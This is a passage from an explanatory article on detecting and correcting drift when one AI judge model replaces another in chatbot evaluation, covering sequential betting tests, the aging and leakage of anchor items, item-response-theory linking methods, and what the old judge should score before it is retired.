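where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. A second series of bets tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1 and the gambler has no way to make money reliably. The chance that wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however often someone checks. With five criteria, two directions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 100. By contrast, an ordinary z-test that Li repeated after each anchor gave a false alarm in 75%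 of runs where nothing had changed.

A separate test monitors the chatbot. The method attributes a change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the chatbot alarm within a set number of items, and otherwise to the chatbot. If both have changed, it still attributes the change to the judge, so the company has to recheck the chatbot after recalibrating the judge.

Li simulated 60 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of chatbot responses. With 200 anchors and one anchor graded for every five new outputs, the method detected the change every time. For summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. The method was very unlikely to attribute the change to the chatbot in these runs, because the new judge was more lenient and the chatbot test reacts only to falling scores. In a harder test with a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed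 the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items for the anchor alarm.

With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the chatbot, which is worse than a slow alarm. With 50 anchors, one anchor grading for every 20 outputs and a shorter waiting period of 50 items, it attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. Evidence had accumulated faster in the chatbot test than in the anchor test.

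This approach still relies on response consistency. If an update makes the judge harsher only on a topic that the anchors don't cover, the anchors' scores will stay the same, and the company will blame its chatbot for a drop in scores that the update caused.

### How anchors age

An anchor can become less useful even if its text stays the same. One cause is leakage, when an anchor and its score enter a judge's training data. Suppose a new judge is one point harsher than the old one but has memorized the published scores of all the anchors. The measured shift is then zero, so every new output is scored one point too low. If the judge has memorized only a quarter of the anchors, the measured shift is 0.75 points. Human tests have a related problem. Liao and colleagues note that candidates tend to remember essay questions, so reusing one can give later candidates advance knowledge and bias the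 comparison.

Ceiling effects are another cause. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out that when a model falls outside the range of a fixed set of anchor questions, too few questions are near its level to measure it well. The paper generates new questions at that level and links them to the existing scale. Evaluators will likewise need stronger anchors as chatbots improve.

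Newer judges may also find real errors that everyone had missed. Suppose one of 20 anchors has a human score of 9, and a new judge correctly gives it a 4 after finding a serious mistake. The new judge's average falls by 0.25 points, and the evaluator may conclude that the judge is harsher. The DIF check described earlier should reveal the outlier, and if the mistake is real, the evaluator should remove the anchor from both versions' averages. Correcting the human score is not enough if the old judge missed the mistake, because only the new judge's score would reflect it. Li adds that if people's idea of quality changes, the old human scores are no longer a valid reference until someone updates them.

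Evaluators can replace anchors gradually, as long as at least one judge grades both the old anchors and the new ones. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparable approach to add new datasets to a benchmark. It keeps the estimated parameters of earlier questions fixed and estimates only those of the new ones. Applied to judges, this would keep the scale stable, but it would also keep the old parameters of any anchor that had leaked or was faulty.

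*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) instead calibrates each period separately, filters the shared items (the anchors), and then aligns the periods using all the remaining anchors together. The anchors need to stay stable only as a group, so a few can become harder or easier if the changes balance out. Neither method helps if most of the anchors have leaked, because they would then all shift in the same direction.

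### What to score before the old judge is retired

If an evaluator has kept the old outputs and their scores, the new judge can grade a random sample of them at any time. This is ordinary trend scoring, and it works even after the old judge has gone. What the evaluator loses at retirement is the ability to get any more scores from the old judge. Before then, the old judge should grade:

- a random sample of archived outputs for a second time, to show how much its scores and ordering change by chance;
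- recent outputs from every domain, including the best ones, because the archive may be weaker than what the new judge will grade;
- spare anchors for later use, which will link future sets to the old scale;
- extra outputs near the pass mark, if the evaluation has one.

The new judge then grades the same items with the same prompt and settings. At least 100 ordinary outputs per domain would be a reasonable start, since Sunkavalli's standard deviations imply a standard error of about 5 to 10 points on the 1000-point scale. Grading 1,000 outputs once with both judges would cost about $8 at that study's prices. The evaluator should also save the raw replies, because a change in the software that extracts scores can look like a change in the judge.

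If the new judge ranks outputs differently from the old one and nobody kept the old outputs for rescoring, it is safer to end the old series of scores and start a new one.
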